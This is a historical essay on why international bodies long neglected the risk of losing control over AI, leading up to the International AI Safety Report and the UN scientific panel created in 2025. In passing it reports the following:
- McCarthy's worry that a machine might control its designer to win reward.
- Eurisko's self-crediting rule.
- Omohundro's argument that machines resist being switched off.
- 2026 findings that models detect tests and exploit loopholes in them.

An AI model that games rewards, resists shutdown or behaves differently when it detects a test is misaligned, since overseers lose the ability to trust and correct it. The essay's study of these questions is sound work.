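The committee followed this in 1989 with a working group on the social implications of artificial intelligence and virtual worlds, under Klaus Brunnstein, a German computer scientist known mainly for his work on data protection and computer viruses. Little is known about the group's first years. By 1998 it had dropped artificial intelligence from its name, and the two workshops it planned for 1999 were on virtual environments and virtual universities. It had no members left by 2006, when IFIP revived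 it to study virtual teams and life online. The only IFIP group assigned to study the social effects of AI therefore seems to have produced very little on the subject.

IFIP also founded a committee on AI itself, Technical Committee 12 (TC12), in 1989. AI researchers already had their own journals, conferences and international organisations. According to the history TC12 published, one of its main objectives was to build working relationships with these and show that IFIP had something to add. Its five original working groups all covered technical subjects: knowledge representation, machine learning, reasoning, natural language, and the development of applications.

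The committee grew out of a workshop on the future of AI research in Detroit in August 1989. The workshop would have been a natural place for the committee's founders to discuss machines beyond human control, if that had worried them. *Book announcement* (Flach, 1991) lists all 16 papers in the resulting book, with section headings for most of them. The papers cover how to educate AI students, whether intelligence requires the manipulation of symbols, and what researchers could learn from animals. One paper, on the future of AI research, ends with the heading "Conclusions: more of the same!" The closest the book comes to discussing a social risk is a short section on whether AI would help or harm traditional skills.

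### The evidence on machines beyond human control

Apart from Sackman's remark, the closest recorded discussion is probably Gotlieb's keynote speech to IFIP's 1980 congress, "Computers - A Gift of Fire". He said that using computers to make decisions could produce overly rigid systems and, especially in government, procedures that failed to meet human needs. This is a concern about control, because an official who cannot overrule a program has lost some of it. But Gotlieb was describing badly designed administrative systems, and he thought the effect of microprocessors on industrial employment was much more serious than their effect on privacy.

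Kreps and Fletcher also counted words in the proceedings of the Human Choice and Computers series. Prominent terms in the 1990 Dublin volume include privacy, ethics, power and sustainability. Across the series, the recurring subjects are work, development, government and information, and ethics becomes more common in later years. Loss of control over machines is not among the themes they identify.

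This evidence is enough to show what the computing bodies cared about most, but it cannot prove that nobody raised the subject. A word count reflects what many contributors discussed, so a single paper on machines escaping control would hardly register. For the first three conferences, Kreps and Fletcher analysed only the editors' introductory material. Section headings are also a rough guide to what papers contain. Someone probably mentioned Wiener's warning in thirty years of conferences. It seems safe to conclude, though, that no committee or working group treated it as a separate subject, and neither IFIP nor the IBI is known to have commissioned a review of it.

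Technical Committee 12 now has working groups on AI governance and on AI for global security, according to IFIP. Neither was among the committee's nine groups after its reorganisation in 2010.

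## Why warnings about machine intelligence found no intergovernmental host

The best-known early warnings about machine intelligence were written for scientists and the general public. There is no sign that any of the writers asked UNESCO, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI) or another intergovernmental body to look into the danger.

### Wiener and Good

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener addressed the readers of *Science*. One of his examples was a machine that plays war games. If the rules for winning differ from what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that brings "a nominal victory on points" and costs the country everything it cares about, including its survival. He compared the problem to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical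 Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out how strongly such passages overlap with later discussions of AI risk.

In his 1956 autobiography, Wiener described turning from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new technology (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017).

In the mid-1960s, the statistician I. J. Good wrote for a narrower audience, publishing an article on the first "ultraintelligent machine" in *Advances in Computers*, a series for specialists. He coined the term "intelligence explosion" for a process in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Good mentioned that the human race might become redundant, but according to *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), he wrote mainly about how researchers might build an ultraintelligent machine.

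### The 1972 meeting at Bellagio

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, held a meeting in June 1972 whose readings included Good's article. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the ten participants to meet at Bellagio, where the second climate workshop took place fifteen years later. Most were AI researchers from universities or companies such as IBM and Xerox, but Michie also invited Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, as a layman.

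Powell found their list of risks, which included "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", computer networks that ran cities without regard for human values, help for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. They proposed research on programs to analyse other programs, and some government monitoring of large databases.

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", doubted before the meeting that it would be much use. He thought people could safely put off setting policy until they understood the technology better. But he saw a danger in machines that improved themselves in ways nobody understood. A machine built to make its designer press a reward button might do so more easily by controlling him than by pleasing him. McCarthy considered existing work of this kind too primitive to be dangerous.

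The participants signed a cautious conclusion that computing already had important social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. They committed themselves to no further work. Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour had told him that the others showed "rather little support". He then tried to hold a second conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants.

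### Michie's poll

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. He probably did, since Powell found the same questionnaire among the papers of the Bellagio meeting, where Michie gave it to participants on the first and last days.

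| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How many years until a computing system shows intelligence at the adult human level? | Split fairly evenly between 20, 50 and more than 50 |
| Will human intellectual and cultural life gain or atrophy? | Most expected a gain |
| How great is the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines? | About half of those who replied: negligible. Most of the rest: substantial. A few: overwhelming |

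Other questions dealt with industrial benefits and with links to brain research.

About half of those who answered the question on takeover therefore thought the risk was at least substantial. This result is striking for 1972, but it is weak evidence about the risk itself because Michie did not report how many people skipped the question, and two people who both chose "substantial" could have meant very different probabilities. He acknowledged that nobody had an objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop or how it would affect society, so he could only record opinions.

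Other researchers also made forecasts. *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) presented a survey of plausible applications to an AI conference and reported a strong mood of optimism.

### An East–West study in 1983

The closest thing to an international assessment of AI in this period came from Austria. Robert Trappl, an AI researcher at the University of Vienna, had become worried about the effects of his field and persuaded the Austrian science ministry to pay for a study. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute with member organisations in East and West, held a three-day meeting for the study in August 1983. The institute is in Laxenburg, where the speakers for the 1979 World Climate Conference had prepared their papers.

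In *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Trappl (1986) recounts inviting twelve AI researchers from nine countries, including the Soviet Union and both German states. He asked them what effects they expected within ten years and, if they were willing to speculate, in the long run. In *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Trappl and Vasko (1983) hoped that the meeting would also show which issues most deserved further research.

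Trappl drew on these papers, the discussion and a large literature search to name the eight most important effects. They included fewer and different jobs, more efficient but more vulnerable weapons, computer surveillance, and a change in the gap between rich and poor countries. He also listed robots with "individuality" and asked how people would see themselves when confronted with a superior intelligence. But he did not list the loss of human control over such an intelligence.

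### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI. Its terms of reference covered "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and cited Good. Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired a panel of 25 leading AI researchers, including themselves. The panel also included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden, a British scholar who had also written for Trappl's study.

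The panel divided into groups on long-term concerns, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of discussion by email and telephone, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. However, they stressed that the biologists had met during a moratorium on their research and a run of rapid discoveries. Progress in AI had been steady, and many researchers found it disappointingly slow.

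*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that panel members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. They still saw value in research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The group on long-term concerns suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

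The panel reported to its own profession and did not submit its findings to any intergovernmental body. Its members presented the findings at an AI conference in Pasadena in July 2009, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), and the chairs published an interim report that August. The final report had not yet appeared, and a 2012 book on the subject reprinted the interim one. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the panel as the root of a much longer study that he went on to establish.

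### A missing body or a missing case

Governments might have failed to assess the danger of machine intelligence because no suitable body existed, or because nobody had a case to put before one, meaning a description of the danger, evidence that other experts could check, and a request for action. The scientists at Villach presented such a case about climate in 1985, to bodies that already existed.

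The obstacles to an AI assessment also differ in how long they lasted. Any obstacle still in place when the UN General Assembly created its AI panel in 2025 did not prevent the panel's creation, so it can explain a delay but not why an assessment was impossible for decades.

### No agency like WMO

Computing had nothing like WMO's network of government scientists. The IBI's member states mostly wanted more computers, and they had no national services whose daily work showed what machines could do.

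This difference helps to explain why governments took up climate fairly quickly once scientists asked them to. But an operational agency isn't essential. ICSU's environment committee assessed nuclear winter without one, and the General Assembly has since created panels on both nuclear war and AI, though no agency monitors either subject as WMO monitors the weather. The lack of such an agency therefore explains why governments were slow to take up machine intelligence.

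### Agendas already full

The computing bodies were already busy with development, data flows, jobs and privacy. A University of British Columbia report, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988), likewise included work, privacy and decision-making among its main issues.

The IBI also had a reason to ignore these warnings. In *The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI)*, it described computing as a remedy for a world that had become too complex for traditional management. But the researchers at Bellagio had feared that computers would make systems too complex for people to control.

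Still, full agendas seem a weak explanation. WMO was busy with forecasting and drought in the 1970s but took up carbon dioxide anyway. Trappl had no existing programme to protect and asked an open question about the long run, yet most of his list would have suited IFIP's committee. IFIP even created a working group on the social implications of AI, but it produced very little on the subject. The agendas probably reflected what most experts considered important, and at most they delayed a body that had already received a serious request.

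### No counterpart to Tolba

Agrawala names Mostafa Tolba's activism as one of the triggers for the IPCC. No head of a UN agency is known to have campaigned for an assessment of machine intelligence.

But when Tolba campaigned for a climate convention, he could cite the SCOPE report and the Villach statement. If he had been campaigning about machine intelligence, with only Wiener's article and Michie's poll to cite, he would have had much less to show a foreign minister.

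Fermín Bernasconi's failed campaign at the IBI for a new "informatics order" suggests that energy was not enough either. Once there was a case to make, a campaigner of Tolba's ability might have brought an AI panel forward by some years. Evidence that an agency head had ignored a well-supported request about machine intelligence would count against this view, but no such episode is known.

### Research for armed forces and companies

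Governments that saw AI as a source of military or commercial advantage had reason to keep foreign assessors away from it. Robert Taylor, a Bellagio participant, had spent five years at the Pentagon's research agency, and several other participants worked in industry. Trappl wrote that defence agencies were employing more and more of his colleagues, and that outsiders knew very little about Soviet military work. He also thought the United States had long had a near monopoly on AI, apart from a small British group, until Japan challenged it in the early 1980s.

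The climate record suggests that military interest need not prevent an assessment. It helped to pay for the International Geophysical Year, and two of the nuclear winter study's main authors worked at an American weapons laboratory. AI researchers also published much of their work openly, and Trappl could invite people from both blocs. The nuclear winter study had no permanent follow-up, which suggests that military interests may do more harm after an assessment.

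Nobody seems to have proposed an assessment of machine intelligence to governments, so it is unknown whether defence agencies or companies would have blocked one. In 2025 governments created a panel even though a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, led the field. Corporate or military control of the research can therefore explain a delay, and perhaps a weak response, but not why governments went so long without any assessment.

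### Nothing to measure and little to assess

Climate researchers had Keeling's measurements, and several groups had estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, so an assessor could compare their estimates and ask why they differed. Nuclear winter researchers had no measurements of a nuclear war, but they could estimate each step from fire to cold and point out the weakest one.

Machine intelligence had no equivalent. An assessor could have described Wiener's and Good's arguments and the opinions Michie had collected, but had no way to narrow the range between "negligible" and "overwhelming". By the 1980s there was plenty to read about AI in general, as the nearly 700 items in the bibliography of Trappl's book show, but much less research on how people might lose control of it. Members of the AAAI panel asked for a better definition of an intelligence explosion more than forty years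 after Good's article appeared.

The lack of research comes closer to explaining why no intergovernmental body took up machine intelligence. Agrawala considers even the climate science of the mid-1970s too thin to have justified a panel, and research on machine-intelligence risk was far thinner, then and for decades afterwards. This explanation would be much weaker if a substantial body of research from those years were found, with results that other scientists could test.

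However, assessors can do useful work without certainty or even a numerical estimate. An international group could have sorted the arguments, defined the terms and listed what nobody knew. The result would have been closer to a research plan than to the kind of report that moved governments to act on climate.

### Researchers who did not ask

Most AI researchers did not want such a study. The Bellagio participants declined to continue, and the AAAI panel cared more about calming the public than alerting governments. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled a general feeling that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field, and its members found them alarmist.

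Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous", and attributes it to worries about funding and to faith in the technology. The funding worries were real, because a government-backed review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to recommend moving British money away from work like Michie's, and the plan for the meeting shifted from threats alone to threats and benefits. But money can't be the whole explanation, because Michie tried hardest to continue the discussion even though his own funding was in danger.

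Distance in time is at least as plausible an explanation. Few of the people Michie polled expected human-level machines within 20 years, and many expected them only after 50. Climate scientists had likewise held back from recommending policy at Villach in 1980, before the expected date of warming moved closer. But the climate scientists had asked for more research and obtained another assessment, while Michie's colleagues would not support even a small study.

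Evidence that someone had asked an international body to take up the warnings and been refused would count against this explanation. Michie came closest to asking. He invited Shirley Williams, a British cabinet minister, to his planned conference in Greece, and at a 1977 workshop in Leningrad he argued for East–West collaboration. But he is not known to have approached UNESCO or IFIP.

A comment published with the 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's report contrasted climate change with the singularity, a supposed point at which AI transforms the world. With the singularity, the comment said, "no one need cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join the effort anyway, mostly for happy reasons. Selman said that within about five years of the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work and progress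 seemed to be accelerating.

For as long as it lasted, the reluctance of AI researchers therefore explains why no intergovernmental body took up the warnings. It also helped keep research scarce. Few people studied the danger because most experts thought it remote, and without such studies the experts had little reason to reconsider. An intergovernmental body would have had to recruit its authors from the same profession, and in 2009 they would probably have told governments not to worry.

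## Whether such a host would have advanced the concern before 2010

A body that told governments in 1976 or 2009 not to worry about intelligent machines could still have been useful if it had kept watching the field and changed its advice as the machines improved. Agrawala worked through alternative histories for climate, but nobody seems to have published a similar study for machine intelligence. The estimates here for three imagined bodies are therefore untested inferences.

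### Rules for an imagined history

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out criteria for counterfactual arguments in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Such an argument should change as few known facts as possible, and the change must be compatible with everything else the argument assumes. For example, anyone who supposes that ICSU commissioned a study of machine intelligence in 1975 must explain why researchers who had just refused to support Michie's study would have written this one. The argument should also spell out how the change leads to the result and agree with what happened in comparable cases.

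The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1991 that a claim about the cause of a single event contains a counterfactual. Blaming the neglect of machine intelligence on a missing institution therefore implies that the institution would have made a difference. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow reported in 2001 that experts judged alternative outcomes more probable after imagining them in detail, which is a reason to keep the scenarios short.

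Biologists' warnings about their own research and astronomers' warnings about a rare catastrophe help answer this question. Both risks found international hosts, so the cases can show what a host changes but not how often a risk finds one.

### ICSU's committee on genetic experimentation

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. Participants at the Asilomar meeting of February 1975 replaced this pause with safety precautions.

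ICSU formed a temporary group that September and a permanent Committee on Genetic Experimentation (COGENE) in October 1976, 27 months after Berg's letter. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, credits much of this speed to John Kendrew. Kendrew had become ICSU's secretary general at about the time of the letter, and he also led the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a society of leading researchers. Berg preferred ICSU to the World Health Organization, which he had been reluctant to invite to Asilomar because he thought it too bureaucratic. Russell found that the UN agencies had little effect on the safety rules.

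*Research Monitored* (La Vergne, 1976), a news item in Harvard's student newspaper, described the job of the new committee, COGENE, as monitoring genetic research internationally. In practice, COGENE gave advice. Even around 1990 it had only $20,000 a year of its own, according to its *General report*, and relied on co-sponsors for its larger activities.

The committee first met in May 1977 and set up working groups on safety rules, training and risk. The risk group used questionnaires and the results of other organisations' workshops, and reported in 1978 that it had found no risk unique to recombinant DNA. By then the United States and Britain had their own rules, and other countries were copying them. Russell concludes that the committee's findings came relatively late in the debate.

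ICSU's committee, COGENE, claims an important part in relaxing "excessively stringent" rules, through a 1979 report and a conference that April at Wye College in England. The dates make this doubtful for the first big relaxation. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that EMBO's advisory committee called for looser rules in November 1977. EMBO then held a workshop with American officials at Ascot in January 1978, and the United States adopted most of the workshop's recommendations that December, four months before the Wye conference. COGENE may have helped with later changes. Two scientists sat on both committees, which makes the committees' influence hard to separate.

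The Wye conference also damaged the committee's reputation. Its organisers wanted a calm discussion without publicity and at first gave participants the impression that no journalists would attend, but eventually admitted three, among 143 participants. Several scientists known for doubting the safety of the work were absent. *Nature* complained that the view of the risks as negligible "went through on the nod". Edward Yoxen, whom Russell quotes, called the committee in effect "a pressure group for minimal regulation".

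The committee seems to have been largely right about the danger. EMBO paid for an experiment that joined DNA from a mouse virus to bacterial DNA and measured how infectious the combinations were. None was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so. But Russell objects to some of the reasoning people used to relax the rules. They pointed to years of work without an accident, although few experiments had looked for hazards. A 1977 workshop had concluded that it was virtually impossible to turn the standard laboratory strain of bacteria into the cause of an epidemic, but it had not settled whether the strain could pass its new genes to ordinary gut bacteria.

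A committee on machine intelligence would have had the same argument from the absence of accidents, but no experiment like the mouse experiment to test it. Its members would also have had less reason to take part. American geneticists faced a real prospect of legislation and a risk of legal liability, both of which Grace covers in a case study of Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. AI researchers in the 1970s had little reason to fear either.

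ICSU's committee lasted and took up other subjects. It ran at least one training course a year in developing countries, and in 1987 it held a workshop with SCOPE on releasing engineered organisms into the environment. But it did not become scientists' only route to governments. Dixon reports in *Genetic Engineers Call for Regulation* that scientists at a conference in Cardiff asked a British government adviser to take their concerns about released microbes to the OECD. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council* had found "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on such organisms, though it urged governments to share what they learned about the risks.

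### Asteroid impacts and the UN outer-space committee

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on the present danger of impacts the following year, but little happened for a decade. Congress asked for a plan in 1990, and NASA's advisers proposed a telescope survey in 1992. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, a target it reached a few years late.

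The UN set up its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space in 1959. In 1999, a UN space conference in Vienna called for better coordination on asteroids, and in 2001 the committee formed a team to work on it. The team took twelve years to agree on a design. On 15 February 2013, while the committee's scientific subcommittee was meeting in Vienna to consider the proposals, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. It injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. As with the IPCC and the heat of 1988, the event came too late to have caused the plan, though it may have helped.

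Under the plan, the International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and tells governments about a threatening object, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to work out how to deflect it. The UN General Assembly welcomed both in December 2013, 33 years after Alvarez's paper and 14 years after the Vienna conference.

By then NASA had already found most of the largest asteroids, so the UN committee did little to create the concern or produce the measurements. It contributed a procedure that settled in advance who should inform governments, and this had its first serious use in 2025. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The network had agreed to issue a warning when the chance of an impact passed 1 per cent, and it did so on 29 January. The estimate rose to about 3 per cent in February before further observations all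 but ruled out a collision with Earth.

The outer-space committee needed more than a decade to agree on two advisory groups, even though astronomers could calculate orbits and count the objects they had found. A UN body seems unlikely to have moved faster on a danger that nobody could measure.

### An assessment in the mid-1970s

The smallest departure from what happened would have been for ICSU, which IFIP had joined in 1970, to give Michie the £4,000 he wanted and form a committee around his study in about 1975. ICSU could have afforded this, and its rules allowed it. Finding authors would have been harder, though an invitation from ICSU carried more prestige than one from Michie and might have persuaded a few.

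Besides published warnings and opinions, the committee could have assessed programs that played modest chess or moved simulated blocks in response to typed instructions. It would very probably have concluded that no machine was close to general intelligence and that someone should look again later, which would have been a fair reading of the evidence.

Such a committee's most useful product might have been a list of problems. McCarthy's reward-button problem, for example, was specific enough for others to study, though whether anyone would have done so is speculative. British funding for AI was shrinking, and a committee saying that the danger was remote would have given no agency a reason to fund the work.

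### A surviving IBI in the late 1980s

More of the history would have to change for the IBI to survive. Suppose France had stayed, persuaded Italy and Spain to keep paying, and brought UNESCO's new computing programme into the bureau. IFIP's two new groups on AI could then have supplied the scientists, much as ICSU did for WMO.

There was more to assess by this time. Trappl had collected expert opinion from both sides of the Cold War. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which invented rules of thumb and rated them, had produced a small working example of McCarthy's worry: a rule that raised its own rating by taking credit for other rules' discoveries. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec plotted decades of growth in computing power and estimated that cheap machines would match the brain's by about 2030.

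Moravec's curve of computing power was the period's closest equivalent to Keeling's curve of carbon dioxide. The bureau could have paid someone to update it every year. But no accepted theory linked computing power to intelligence the way physics linked carbon dioxide to temperature, so a sceptic could accept every point on the curve and still deny that it showed progress towards machine intelligence.

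The bureau's members would probably not have cared much either way. They had joined to get computers, and a report for them would have dealt mainly with jobs, dependence on foreign technology and the gap between rich and poor countries. The United States would still have stayed out, and many of the leading AI researchers worked there. The market for specialised AI computers had also collapsed in 1987. Of the three imagined bodies, this one requires the largest change to history and is the least likely to have helped.

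### A UN panel in the 2000s

The UN held a World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments could have created a scientific panel on machine intelligence by adding one paragraph to the summit's final text, but none is known to have asked for one. The scenario therefore also needs a government to sponsor the idea, as Malta did for climate at the General Assembly. The panel would also have started during a dispute over American control of the internet's address system, which took up much of the summit.

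The panel would have had better arguments to assess, though they still concerned machines nobody had built. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2003 about the dangers of a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of machine intelligence in 2007. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off.

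A first report around 2010 would probably have been as sceptical as the AAAI panel of 2008–09, since many of its authors would have come from the same small group of leading researchers.

### Likely and speculative effects

None of the three bodies would probably have made governments worry about machine intelligence before 2010. Their other effects are less certain.

| Possible effect | Closest real case | Judgement |
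|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and a list of open questions | COGENE's survey of national safety rules | Likely |
| Officials who understood the subject | The IPCC, by Ripert's account | Speculative, and only with governments as members |
| A quicker response once AI improved | The 2025 asteroid warning | Speculative, because the body had to survive |
| An early consensus that the risk was negligible | COGENE's 1978 finding | Likely |
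| Capture by other disputes | The IBI's "informatics order" | Likely for the IBI, plausible for a UN panel |
| Loss of credibility when AI stalled | None close | Unlikely unless the body had issued a warning |

The strongest argument for a host is that governments might have responded sooner. If the UN panel had started in 2005 and reported as often as the IPCC, its second assessment would have appeared in about 2016. By then, on Selman's account, many AI researchers had changed their minds about the risk. Governments did not commission an international assessment of advanced AI until November 2023, so the panel might have gained them about seven years. But they would have had to pay for a decade of reports that contained little cause for concern. The AGGG lasted four years, and IFIP's group on the social implications of AI dropped the subject within nine years. ICSU's genetics committee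 is a more encouraging example, but it survived by turning to training and genome research.

The most likely harm from such a host would have been an early report dismissing the concern. Climate scientists moved past their own early caution, and Malone publicly reversed himself within about two years, but he had new estimates to cite. AI researchers had little comparable evidence before machine perception improved in the early 2010s. Until then, an official finding that the danger was negligible could have discouraged the few people working on it and the donors who paid them. We can only guess how much, since most of them already knew that the profession disagreed and carried on anyway.

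## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

### The 2018 proposal and the Bletchley summit

In December 2018 France and Canada announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. The United States objected when they took the idea to the G7, a group of large rich democracies, and the plan changed considerably. The resulting body, the Global Partnership on AI, started work in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the United States and the European Union, and a secretariat at the OECD. Its experts worked on responsible AI, data, the future of work and commercial uses of the technology, subjects similar to those of IFIP's committee on computers and society. It did not publish regular assessments of the science, and loss of control was not one of its main subjects. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's own work on AI.

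By then AI researchers had become much more willing to ask governments for help. In May 2023 hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too.

The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration that listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the sources of substantial risk. Wiener had raised this concern in his article 63 years earlier. The governments accepted no limits on AI development, but they commissioned a report on the state of the science.

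### How the International AI Safety Report works

Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. He is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's main prize. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report* (2024), had 75 contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 100 contributors, and the OECD also nominated a member of the panel.

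A team of writers drafts the text, and the nominees and outside reviewers comment on it. The reviewers have included people from civil society groups and from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The experts, led by Bengio, have full discretion over the content. A government's nominee can object to a sentence but, unlike an IPCC delegate, cannot block it.

The arrangement depends heavily on one government. Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, coordinated the interim edition, according to the institute's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the next one.

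| Date | Edition | Position on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Current systems lack the abilities needed; experts disagree about future ones |
| January 2025 | First full report | Current systems still lack the abilities; expert views on future systems run from implausible to likely |
| October and November 2025 | Two short updates, on capabilities and on safeguards | Some models can recognise that they are being tested |
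| February 2026 | Second full report | Current systems still lack the abilities, but are improving in relevant areas such as working on their own |

The 2025 edition described loss of control as a future situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Expert opinion on how likely this is was almost as divided as in Michie's poll of 1972, but there were now experiments to assess. The February 2026 edition reported that models more often told tests apart from real use and found loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its developer can learn little from a good result about how it will behave afterwards. These findings are evidence of how far anyone can trust safety testing, and only indirectly of whether people will lose control of AI.

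At a meeting on 20 February 2026, Bengio named AI agents as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). An agent is a system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, often with access to the internet and passwords. He was concerned that people oversee such systems less closely.

The report does not recommend policies, but some readers miss this. When Bengio presented the first full edition in Paris, Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) described it as pushing for tighter regulation. The mistake is understandable, because the same story reported Bengio's warning about a race between companies. A chairman who campaigns makes it harder for others to treat his assessment as neutral, even if its writers were careful.

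### Resolution 79/325

Bengio's report was first commissioned at a summit and has no permanent place in any international organisation. The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces it to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology adopted in September 2024, governments promised to create the panel.

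The UN General Assembly set the panel's terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can issue shorter briefs on particular subjects. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs report on progress to the Assembly up to twice a year, and the panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new meeting of governments and others that lasts no more than two days.

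The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. Drafts published by the UN (2025) show how this exclusion widened. The second draft mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact. In the third, of 24 June, negotiators limited the resolution itself to that domain, and in the fourth, of 17 July, they extended the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue do. So if an army lost control of an autonomous system, the incident would apparently fall outside the panel's mandate.

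The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States objected to the panel only later, although it was willing to stand alone that day. According to the UN's record of the meeting, it cast the only vote against a text on another subject.

The panel's future isn't secure. The Assembly may reconsider its terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session that opens in September 2027, although the present members serve until February 2029.

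### The selection of members and the vote

Anyone could apply through an open call. Secretary-General António Guterres had to recommend 40 people, with no more than two of the same nationality or from the same employer and none from the UN's own staff. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the Inquirer, and the UN's digital office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) reviewed the applications. The final list covers 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

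On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the whole list. The UN's account of the meeting records 117 votes in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The news agency AP (2026) called this overwhelming, which is true of the states that took part, but 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not.

The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not regulate or stifle a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. She also objected to how the UN had chosen the members, which she considered opaque, and to the influence authoritarian governments might have.

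The charge that the panel amounts to regulation is weak, because the panel can only review research, not make rules. The complaint about how its members were selected is stronger. The UN published its criteria, but the Assembly had to accept or reject all 40 names together. Mexico supported the panel but regretted having to vote on the list as a whole. Ukraine also supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's ties to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

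The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. It elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The panel first met in person in Madrid in April.

### Independence from governments, companies and the UN

Much of the negotiation in 2025 was about whom the panel should be independent of. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI talks, describes the arguments in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance, and to have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for governments to influence it.

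The rich countries mostly won. Governments can nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General only has to give the nominations "due consideration". Each member has also promised, as a UN expert on mission, not to take instructions from any government or other source. But developing countries had a reasonable case. Most of the companies and much of the research are in a few rich countries and China, and a government with no formal link to the panel may find it harder to get its concerns studied.

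Nearly all the negotiators wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, which pay for a great deal of AI research. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members to keep their disclosures up to date.

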